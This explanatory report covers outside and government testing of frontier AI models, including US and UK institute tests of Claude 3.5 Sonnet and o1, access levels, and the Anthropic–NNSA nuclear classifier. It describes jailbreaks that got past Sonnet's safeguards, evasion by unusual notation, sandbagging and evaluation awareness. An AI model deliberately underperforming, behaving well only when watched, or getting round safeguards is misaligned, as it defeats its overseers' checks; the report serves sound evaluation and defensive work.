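# Specialist outside assessments of AI systems and the role of government AI safety institutes

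## Who tests AI systems from outside, and why specialists are needed

In a third-party assessment, a body outside the company that built an AI model tests or reviews the model, its safeguards or the company's safety claims. Safeguards are all the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, including trained refusals, filters and account controls. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange these assessments mainly for severe harms: help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyber attack, child sexual abuse imagery, and models that deceive people or act on their own. The assessors range from small non-profit research groups to government institutes. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, done before the public can use the model.

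In 2025, Anthropic gave two outside assessors access to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. They were Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that both had less than a week. Apollo found low rates of deception but worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic included the outside findings in its system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model.

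### The steps of an assessment

Most assessments follow much the same steps, starting with a decision about which model, harm and questions to cover. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes in detail how one assessor works. The institute picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. It then picks risks by how much harm they could do, whether government has special knowledge of them, and whether somebody else already covers them. Staff work out how an ability could lead to a harm, such as which coding skills a person would need to attack critical infrastructure, and look for relevant tests. They write down the method, the scoring and a draft of the report before they start testing the model. They do this partly because it is good scientific practice and partly because the model's release is often close, which leaves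 too little time to design tests properly once the assessment has begun.

The next step is the contract, for which Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the test. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It recommends clauses on destroying data, on the date when access ends, and on how many hours an assessor has to tell the developer about a dangerous ability. Assessors also seek protection. UK AISI asks for guarantees that the developer will not log its tests, because a developer that had the questions could train its models on them.

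UK AISI tests models in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, reading individual successes and failures and devising new attacks on the safeguards. The top tier takes several weeks and adds full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model in long, open-ended sessions. It sometimes includes an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. At every tier, a good deal of the effort goes into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to get the model's best performance. Testers who do this badly will underestimate what the model can do. By the institute's own estimates, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was enough time for the automated tests and little more.

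The assessor then reports to the developer, if possible early enough for the developer to repair a safeguard before release. The public may see only a summary in the system card. Outside results are also hard to interpret without the developer's own results for comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests how far models can work by themselves, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This gave some assurance, but METR had to trust that OpenAI's statement was accurate.

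The developer still decides whether to release the model. Its safety policy usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. An outside result is one piece of evidence about whether the model has reached a threshold. UK AISI does not claim to certify systems because it thinks the science is too young for an assessor to declare one safe.

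### Who the assessors are

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Apollo looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular, a security firm, tests attack skills, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing. Consultancies and individual experts, such as biologists or professional penetration testers, work under contract to supply knowledge of one subject. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

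Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block a release. According to Hurel and colleagues, it tested 30 models in its first two years.

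The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too has depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

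### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider does. The Frontier Model Forum identifies three things an outsider can add. Its account draws on its member firms' practice, so it describes how developers use assessors rather than what a sceptical public might want from them.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own, an assessor can rerun those tests with the same prompts and scoring. The assessor can also check whether a test measures the right thing, without running the model. A quiz on pathogens may show only that a model knows microbiology, when the real obstacle for a would-be weapon maker is the laboratory work, and noticing this takes someone who has done that work. A third kind of check looks for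 gaps in the whole argument from test results to release, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none.

Robustness means testing the developer's claim with tests the assessor designed. The Forum's examples are METR, which has its own suites of tasks for autonomous work, and Apollo, which has its own methods for detecting scheming. Robustness also includes adversarial testing, in which the assessor tries to get around the safeguards as a malicious user would, perhaps by writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation. The Forum adds that the company's own staff could do open-ended assessment if they were independent enough of the teams they were checking, though they would not be a third party in the usual sense.

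In supplementation, a developer that lacks expertise or staff brings in outsiders to design or run tests for its internal use, rather than to judge a safety claim. A biosecurity specialist may spot a risk in a harmless-looking biology task that an AI researcher would miss. An experienced attacker can say whether a model's hacking skills would work against a real network. The Forum calls such specialist expertise the most common form of supplementation, and it spares a developer the cost of a large permanent team for every possible risk.

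A statement that outside experts took part in testing can mean that they reran the developer's tests and disagreed, or that the developer hired a biologist to write some questions. Both are useful, but only experts who are free to disagree with the developer give the public a reason to trust the result.

### What access lets an assessor find out

The value of an outside assessment depends heavily on what the assessor can access. In an invented example, an assessor puts twenty questions about growing a dangerous microbe to the public versions of model A and model B. Each refuses eighteen and answers two correctly, so each scores 10 per cent. The assessor then tests a helpful-only version of each, which has no trained refusals. Model A still answers only two correctly, while model B answers sixteen. Model A could not have correctly answered the questions it refused, but model B could have answered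 most of them, and anyone who gets around its refusals can obtain those answers. The assessor could not have found this difference by testing only the public versions.

For this reason the AI Security Institute asks for both the helpful-only version, to measure ability, and the release version, to measure safeguards. It also asks to be able to switch filters on and off and to talk regularly with the developer's own testers. Even a helpful-only model may perform below its full ability, either because the assessor prompts it poorly or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

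In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels. Each level includes access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it, and higher levels add to what the lower ones provide.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Prompts and outputs, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, its system prompt (standing instructions), basic statements about internal tests; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses; a rough ceiling on ability; whether a failure is a refusal |
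| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Fine-tuning (further training) on the assessor's own data, the probabilities behind each piece of output, the responses of safety filters, a detailed account of internal test methods | Abilities that prompting alone leaves hidden; more exact estimates from fewer runs; weak points in the filters |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | The model's internal activity, the safety filters themselves, full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour and signs of sandbagging; whether the developer's reported results hold up |

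The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Even the lowest level requires about four times as long as Apollo and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reach AL2 today. AL3 is more speculative because the evidence that white-box methods uncover more comes from openly available models, and no outside assessor had piloted them on a closed one. Embedded assessment, which gives outsiders access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, does not fit neatly on this scale.

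The labels are not yet used consistently either. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but put the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at AL2 rather than AL1. A developer and an assessor could agree to "AL1" and find out only after work begins that they meant different things.

### The security case for limiting access

Most of what helps an outside assessor examine an AI model would also help someone steal it. Hurel and colleagues studied this problem in three workshops in late 2025, consulting 39 experts in all, with support from Google, an AI developer. They considered only closed models and left out testing by government regulators.

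They list seven risks. An intruder might steal the model, either by copying its weights (the numbers that training produces) or by distillation, which means training an imitation on its answers. The intruder might also learn enough about the model's training to rebuild its abilities, alter the model, or learn how to get past its safeguards. The remaining risks are familiar from ordinary computer security: accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and an account that stays open after the contract ends.

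The report then rates each type of access against each risk as high, medium or low. The ability to change a model's internals is rated the riskiest, because a hidden backdoor persists and affects every later user. Plain querying is among the safest, but a patient adversary could still use it to distill the model. Test results are sensitive too, because a list of prompts that broke the safeguards shows others how to break them. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that a dishonest assessor could use a helpful-only model to mount an attack.

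Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of these threats are hypothetical, that their ratings are indicative, and that some of their real-world examples do not concern outside testing. None of the examples involves a contracted assessor leaking a closed model. The closest is Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and it then appeared in full on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of a clear case is only weakly reassuring.

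They conclude that developers should let assessors in under controls that match the risk: sealed computing environments for work on weights, logged sessions, credentials that expire automatically, and staff vetting. UK AISI already gives each developer and each pre-deployment test a code name and restricts information to named groups. Such measures require money and staff time from both developers and assessors. A government institute or a large security firm can absorb that more easily than a small non-profit, so strict security rules may worsen the existing shortage of assessors.

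### Dividing the work

Because there are few assessors and admitting them carries some risk, it matters who takes on which test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues offer criteria for deciding who should build a test, rather than who should run it or interpret the result. They acknowledge that these roles are hard to separate, since it is hard to interpret a test without knowing how it was built. They consider four arrangements: a safety institute builds the test alone, an institute builds it with experts under contract, an independent group builds it with outside funding, or the developer builds it.

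Choosing who should build a test means asking first who is able to build it, then which of them are suitable. Some criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how much it matters that the builder really wants to prevent the harm. Others concern the method: how deep the access must go, what the test costs, what technical skill it takes, and whether a public body could verify the finished test.

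In one of their worked examples, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to the institutes. An uplift study that uses only public biology needs neither, so for that they would fund several independent groups and perhaps require developers to build some tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for black-box tests of cyber misuse, although they consider the expertise for those less rare.

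The criteria can conflict, most obviously knowledge and independence. The developer knows the model best, already has full access and can often move fastest, but it also has the most to gain from a reassuring result. An independent group has less at stake, though it still has a financial interest if next year's income depends on the same developer. A government institute is publicly funded and accountable to the public, but may be slow to build expertise in a new field. Urgency favours the fastest assessor, while a serious risk calls for the most disinterested one, which may well be a different body. Secrecy adds a further difficulty because people with security clearances are easiest to find in government, while much of the expertise in testing models is in the private sector. Outsiders also cannot readily repeat a classified test.

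A public body could check tests built by the developer instead of building its own. This should work when the test is a set of questions with clear answers. It is less promising where expertise is scarce, because a body that could not have built the test may not notice what is missing from it.

Thurnherr and colleagues do not say how much weight each criterion should get. For the biological uplift study, they say the choice depends on how urgent the decision-makers think the test is and how highly they rank preventing the harm. The decision-maker is usually the developer, which chooses whom to invite and negotiates the terms, except where a law now requires an outside assessor.

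## The US and UK institutes test models before release, 2024 and 2025

Neither institute could demand a model from a developer, so both had to get early access by agreement. The UK already had some access to leading companies' models when it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the chair's statement from the UK government (2023), a number of countries and the companies building the most advanced models agreed on the second day to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The law firm Pinsent Masons' news item *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Ten countries and the European Union joined them.

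In a press release, the UK government wrote that governments have a role in seeing that outside safety testing occurs. This wording was loose enough that a government could either test models itself or make sure that somebody else did. The participants also hoped to agree on shared testing standards, but only "in due course", as the UK government (2023) put it in a separate statement on the testing session. Britain got a more definite result when the companies agreed to deepen that existing access. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, welcomed the agreement in a speech that the UK government (2023) published. He wanted the new British institute to have its tests ready for the models due out in 2024.

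On 29 August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for US AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release. US AISI and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and US AISI planned to work with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

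Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The terms NIST made public did not require developers to act on the institute's feedback or give it access for a minimum period, and they did not empower the institute to hold back a release. SC Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the arrangement and thought it important that such testing happen at the national level. The parties renegotiated the agreements in 2026.

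### How the institutes set up the joint tests

Within two months of the announcement, the two institutes were jointly testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. In both cases they gave the developer their initial findings before the release. NIST published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model came out, and the o1 results 13 days after.

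The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) leaves out safeguards. The institutes gave no reason, but OpenAI had supplied a version without some of the protections planned for the public model, so they would have learned little about the released product by testing that version's safeguards.

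Each institute ran its own tests in every domain, and the two discussed their methods and how to interpret the results as they went.

| Domain | US AISI's tasks | UK AISI's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set on practical laboratory research | Findings unpublished |
| Cyber attack | Cybench, 40 challenges from public hacking competitions | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
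| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which a model tries to improve a machine-learning system | 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, over half of them adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with publicly known jailbreaks | Public and private sets of harmful requests, with public and private jailbreaks |

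(A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.)

US AISI used public benchmarks, which other researchers can rerun, while UK AISI relied more on private tasks, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. Sonnet scored slightly lower on UK AISI's private hacking challenges than on its public ones. This could mean the model had seen some of the public challenges in training, but the institute thought the numbers were too small to be sure.

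Both institutes also drew on specialists elsewhere in government. For o1, staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In Britain, the Home Office (the interior ministry) suggested items for a private set of test prompts requesting help with crimes.

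For most tasks the testers turned the model into an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. Each prompt described the task and the available tools and included a record of what the model had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the testers' software ran it in a sealed computing environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached its limit, which was 100 messages for the Cybench challenges. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, software for taking compiled programs apart.

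Before the main run, staff tried the set-up on separate practice tasks, read the records by hand and fixed whatever was hindering the model. They used separate tasks because tuning an agent on the test tasks would inflate its score. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. Some problems remained after the first full run, so the institutes made more fixes and ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

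### Capability results

The institutes compared each new model with older ones that the public could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. Releasing a model that is no better at hacking than one that has been on sale for months probably adds little danger. If the new model is much better, experience with the older one is a less reliable guide to its risks.

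For hacking tasks, the institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. An attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and try again, so this measure is closer to real use than a single attempt would be. UK AISI's experts also graded each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

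| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, where 100% is the best human result (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
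| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures are for 2024 models and predate the 2026 cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The institutes reported o1's apprentice-level figure as 46% in their summary but 36% in their detailed results. NIST also gives 36%.

The clearest advance was o1's on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved and three others, all in cryptography. But no model in either test solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. In the Sonnet test, every model also failed UK AISI's three challenges at practitioner level or above.

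UK AISI also examined how close Sonnet had come when it failed. Staff gave the model hints, or stepped in when it was stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one hard challenge with three weaknesses to exploit, it regularly found two but could not complete the central part even with extra hints. In an easier one, staff gave it the right strategy and a partly written program, and it still could not produce a working attack. This testing is slow, and the institute did it for only three challenges, but it gives more information than a failed score about whether a novice working with the model would succeed.

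Most of the other differences are too small to mean much. At apprentice level the Sonnet test had 14 challenges, so the gap between 36% and 29% is one challenge. The upgraded Sonnet also appears in both reports, and its scores changed between November and December. Its apprentice-level score rose from 36% of 14 challenges to 46% of 13. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI doubled the number of attempts and changed the limits on each one. The institutes gave a margin of error with most results, but they noted in the o1 report that it does not cover changes in the agent's design.

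The comparisons may also understate what the OpenAI models can do. In the Sonnet test, the institutes tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models to avoid missing a real increase in dangerous ability, so the OpenAI models might have done better with agents built for them. The early o1's faulty tool use probably lowered its scores too. On a group of tasks that give the model tools that may be broken, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its preview version 73%. The institutes did not say how much of that gap came from the faults in the version they tested.

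### Biology

LAB-Bench tests skills such as reading DNA sequences, planning the steps for copying a gene and finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Researchers with doctorate-level expertise had already answered the same questions, which gave US AISI a human standard. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below the experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. US AISI then gave it a Python interpreter with standard biology packages, because the human experts had been allowed to use tools on some questions. With these tools, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. Testing only without tools would therefore have missed an ability that an ordinary user could bring out fairly easily.

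In its test of o1, US AISI examined whether the multiple-choice format was inflating the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so the model had to produce an answer rather than choose one. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some questions right by ruling out poor options. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as a fragment length of 380 where the answer key had 379. Strict marking counts these as failures, but someone in a laboratory might find them useful.

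Neither exercise tested knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate into real risks, and that laboratory uplift studies would be better evidence. Multiple-choice questions work best for showing that a model falls well short of experts, and on some sets of questions these models no longer did. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reached a different view.

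### Safeguards

The most critical findings of 2024 concerned Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI posed harmful requests using variants of publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with most of the requests in every category. UK AISI tested the new model with an unmodified attack it had developed against the June version. The new Sonnet complied with 78% of a selection of HarmBench requests on the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts.

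A jailbreak can make a model less competent, so its answers may be of little use to a criminal even when it complies. UK AISI checked for this by applying the same attack to harmless science questions. Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, from 60.6% without the attack to 60.1% with it. The institute also tested the model as an agent with imitation tools for tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. A simple general-purpose attack raised its compliance rate from 13% to 84%.

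An automated judge scored the answers. UK AISI staff read at least 80 of the answers it marked as compliant for each combination of model, attack and set of requests, and agreed with more than 90% of those ratings. The new Sonnet resisted one further public attack better than the June version did, and another worse.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes said this was in line with earlier research on other companies' models. They added that a developer also has protections outside the model, such as account controls, which the institutes had not tested. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* does not mention any change Anthropic made in response.

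### Time and access

Both joint reports describe the testing window only as "a limited period". The institutes expected users to find further ways to improve the models' performance after release and, in Sonnet's case, to get round its safeguards more thoroughly. UK AISI said the limited time prevented it from estimating the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. The institutes had also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks, so someone willing to spend more might get better performance.

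In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version close enough to the one the developer will release. This would give assessors more time without delaying a launch. The institute had not worked out how to define "close enough", and the o1 test illustrates the difficulty, since an early version may have faults that the developer later repairs. The institute also wanted developers to share their internal test results, so that it could check whether its own methods drew out as much of a model's capability as theirs did. A large gap would be a sign of poor elicitation.

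A model may also need testing again after release. The institute's reasons for retesting include a new feature such as web search, an option for customers to fine-tune the model, and a newly discovered way round its safeguards. The August 2024 memoranda covered access after release, and in the Sonnet report both institutes planned longer tests of models already in use. Time for testing before launch still remained short, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

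Another problem, mainly for government assessors, is that the details of a finding may be too sensitive for national security reasons to share with a private company, even though the developer may need them to fix the model. UK AISI was still working out how to handle such findings when it wrote up its lessons.

### OpenAI's wider use of outsiders in 2025

By 2025, outside testing at OpenAI went beyond a single round before a launch. The company described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and for GPT-5, it invited a panel of biology experts to use a helpful-only model. The experts created their own end-to-end scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model gave practical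 help at each step or only general summaries.

OpenAI gave other assessors early versions of models and selected internal results, and kept no record of their data where they needed this. Those testing cyber and biological risks could use models with and without safeguards. Several could read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal sandbagging. This was considerably more internal information than assessors received in the joint tests of 2024.

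OpenAI's fullest account of an exchange with outside assessors concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI worried that a malicious user might retrain the model to be much more dangerous, and it tried to estimate the worst case by doing such retraining itself. Few outside bodies have the computing power to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review it. Over several weeks, it shared test records and details of its method, and the assessors sent back recommendations. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it adopted, with its reasons for rejecting the rest. Readers can therefore see what the assessors asked for and did not get, which the 2024 joint reports do not show.

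OpenAI lists its work with UK AISI and with the US institute, by then called CAISI, separately from these third-party assessments, so the contract terms it quotes may not apply to governments. Other assessors may publish for research purposes, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. Anything a model produces before its public release counts as confidential. The definition includes individual versions, so results from an early version may stay confidential after a later one is released. The institutes did publish results from a pre-release version of o1, so they had either OpenAI's approval or different terms.

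OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors still have an interest in being hired again.

### Whether the results affected a release

OpenAI also writes that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, but its post names no model that the company delayed, altered or withheld because of an outside finding. The biology experts' scores formed part of the overall assessment of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but OpenAI does not say what it would have done differently without them. In the gpt-oss case, the reviewers changed how OpenAI carried out its retraining experiment, which presumably gave the company a better estimate of the risk.

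NIST's accounts of the two joint tests name none either. They record that Anthropic and OpenAI received findings before release, which gave the companies a chance to act on them. The Sonnet case is more telling because the institutes found a serious weakness and Anthropic then released the model. Anthropic may have made unannounced repairs, relied on protections outside the model, or judged that a model well below expert level on most of the biology questions could do limited harm even when jailbroken. The published record is not enough to choose between these explanations.

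Both of the institutes' joint reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that the model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes did not say in advance which scores would concern them, and UK AISI's early lessons treat such thresholds as work still to be done. Without them, a developer can accept all of a report's results and still decide for itself whether they matter.

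A finding may have changed a release without the public learning of it, especially where the assessor needs the developer's permission to publish. To show that this happened, a developer would need to say what the outside assessors found, what it changed in response, and whether the assessors tested the fixed version before launch.

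## Nuclear weapons: Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

The joint tests of 2024 did not cover nuclear weapons. In the United States, much of the knowledge needed for such tests belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, and to the department's national laboratories. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to spot people who want help with a nuclear weapon.

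### Why a developer cannot test this risk alone

A developer can hire biologists to write questions that test a model on biology and to mark the answers, but the people who could do this for nuclear weapons are not allowed to share what they know. American law puts information about how to design and make these weapons in a separate secrecy category, Restricted Data, which has its own computing systems. In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud for secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026).

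If a model gave a detailed answer about a weapon component, the developer's staff could compare it with textbooks and published papers. If the answer went beyond those, they could not tell whether it was true or made up, so the developer could have dangerous text on its servers without recognising it. A weapons scientist could tell, but confirming that the answer was right would itself reveal a secret. Anthropic gave the sensitivity of nuclear information as its reason for going to NNSA.

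Anthropic and NNSA got round the problem by taking the model to people with security clearances. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported the arrangement in November 2024. NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment. The pilot then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. According to an extract in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that NNSA had gone on to test successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and send the company feedback.

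Under this arrangement, the testers could look for whatever they thought dangerous without telling Anthropic what it was, but Anthropic learned only what NNSA was free to share. UK AISI had faced the same difficulty in sharing its own sensitive findings.

### Building the classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. This was presumably possible because a list can describe worrying kinds of questions without including the correct answers.

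Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much like an email spam filter. Anthropic and NNSA tested it on synthetic prompts instead of real conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and NNSA had to protect its secrets. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

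In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all the labels were correct. Missed harmful prompts were the only errors and made up 3.8% of the total, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

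Eighty harmless prompts are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would flag none of the 80 about 45% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 3% would flag none about 9% of the time. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. Reusing prompts would probably have inflated the figures.

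### How false alarms add up

The test also differed from real use because most of its prompts were harmful, whereas hardly anyone who talks to Claude about nuclear subjects is trying to build a bomb. When harmful cases are this rare, even a good classifier's flags are mostly false alarms.

In a hypothetical set of one million conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier catches 95 of them, about the rate in Anthropic's test. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates.

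| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real attempts caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | About half |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 99% of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though it labels 99% of conversations correctly. If Claude refused to answer in every flagged conversation, it would turn away about 10,000 people with harmless questions, such as students, engineers and worried newspaper readers. If a person checked the flags instead, at five minutes each, the work would take more than 800 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with reasonable confidence that a classifier is that accurate, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single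 false alarm.

A second check helps a lot with false alarms. Anthropic uses one in its general filters against harmful requests. A first classifier that takes little compute screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate classifier that takes more. A flag from the first classifier leads to another check rather than a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage. Suppose that in the example the second check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real attempts. About 100 false alarms and 90 real attempts then remain, so nearly half the flags are real. But the system now misses ten of the original 100 attempts, up from five with the first classifier alone.

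### The trial on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude traffic. In an item for the nuclear industry, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) described the approach as blocking worrying conversations, but Anthropic described it as monitoring.

The classifier had raised no false alarms in the test, but it soon raised some in real use. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used what it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and with the extra context correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts do not capture well.

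The classifier also caught some deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, though it gives little evidence of how well the classifier would catch carefully disguised requests. Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. Staff could estimate the false-alarm rate by reading the flagged conversations, but misses are much harder to count because finding them means searching the conversations that the classifier let pass.

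### What outsiders cannot check, and what critics doubt

The public has not seen the risk indicators, the test prompts or the results of NNSA's red-teaming. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Claude ever gave the agency's testers anything dangerous, or who paid for the work. NNSA helped check the labels, which gives some assurance because the agency knows the subject and does not sell the model. But the performance figures come from Anthropic, which also decides what to do about flagged conversations. Publishing the prompts that the classifier missed would be risky, but a second group of specialists with clearances could repeat the test in secret.

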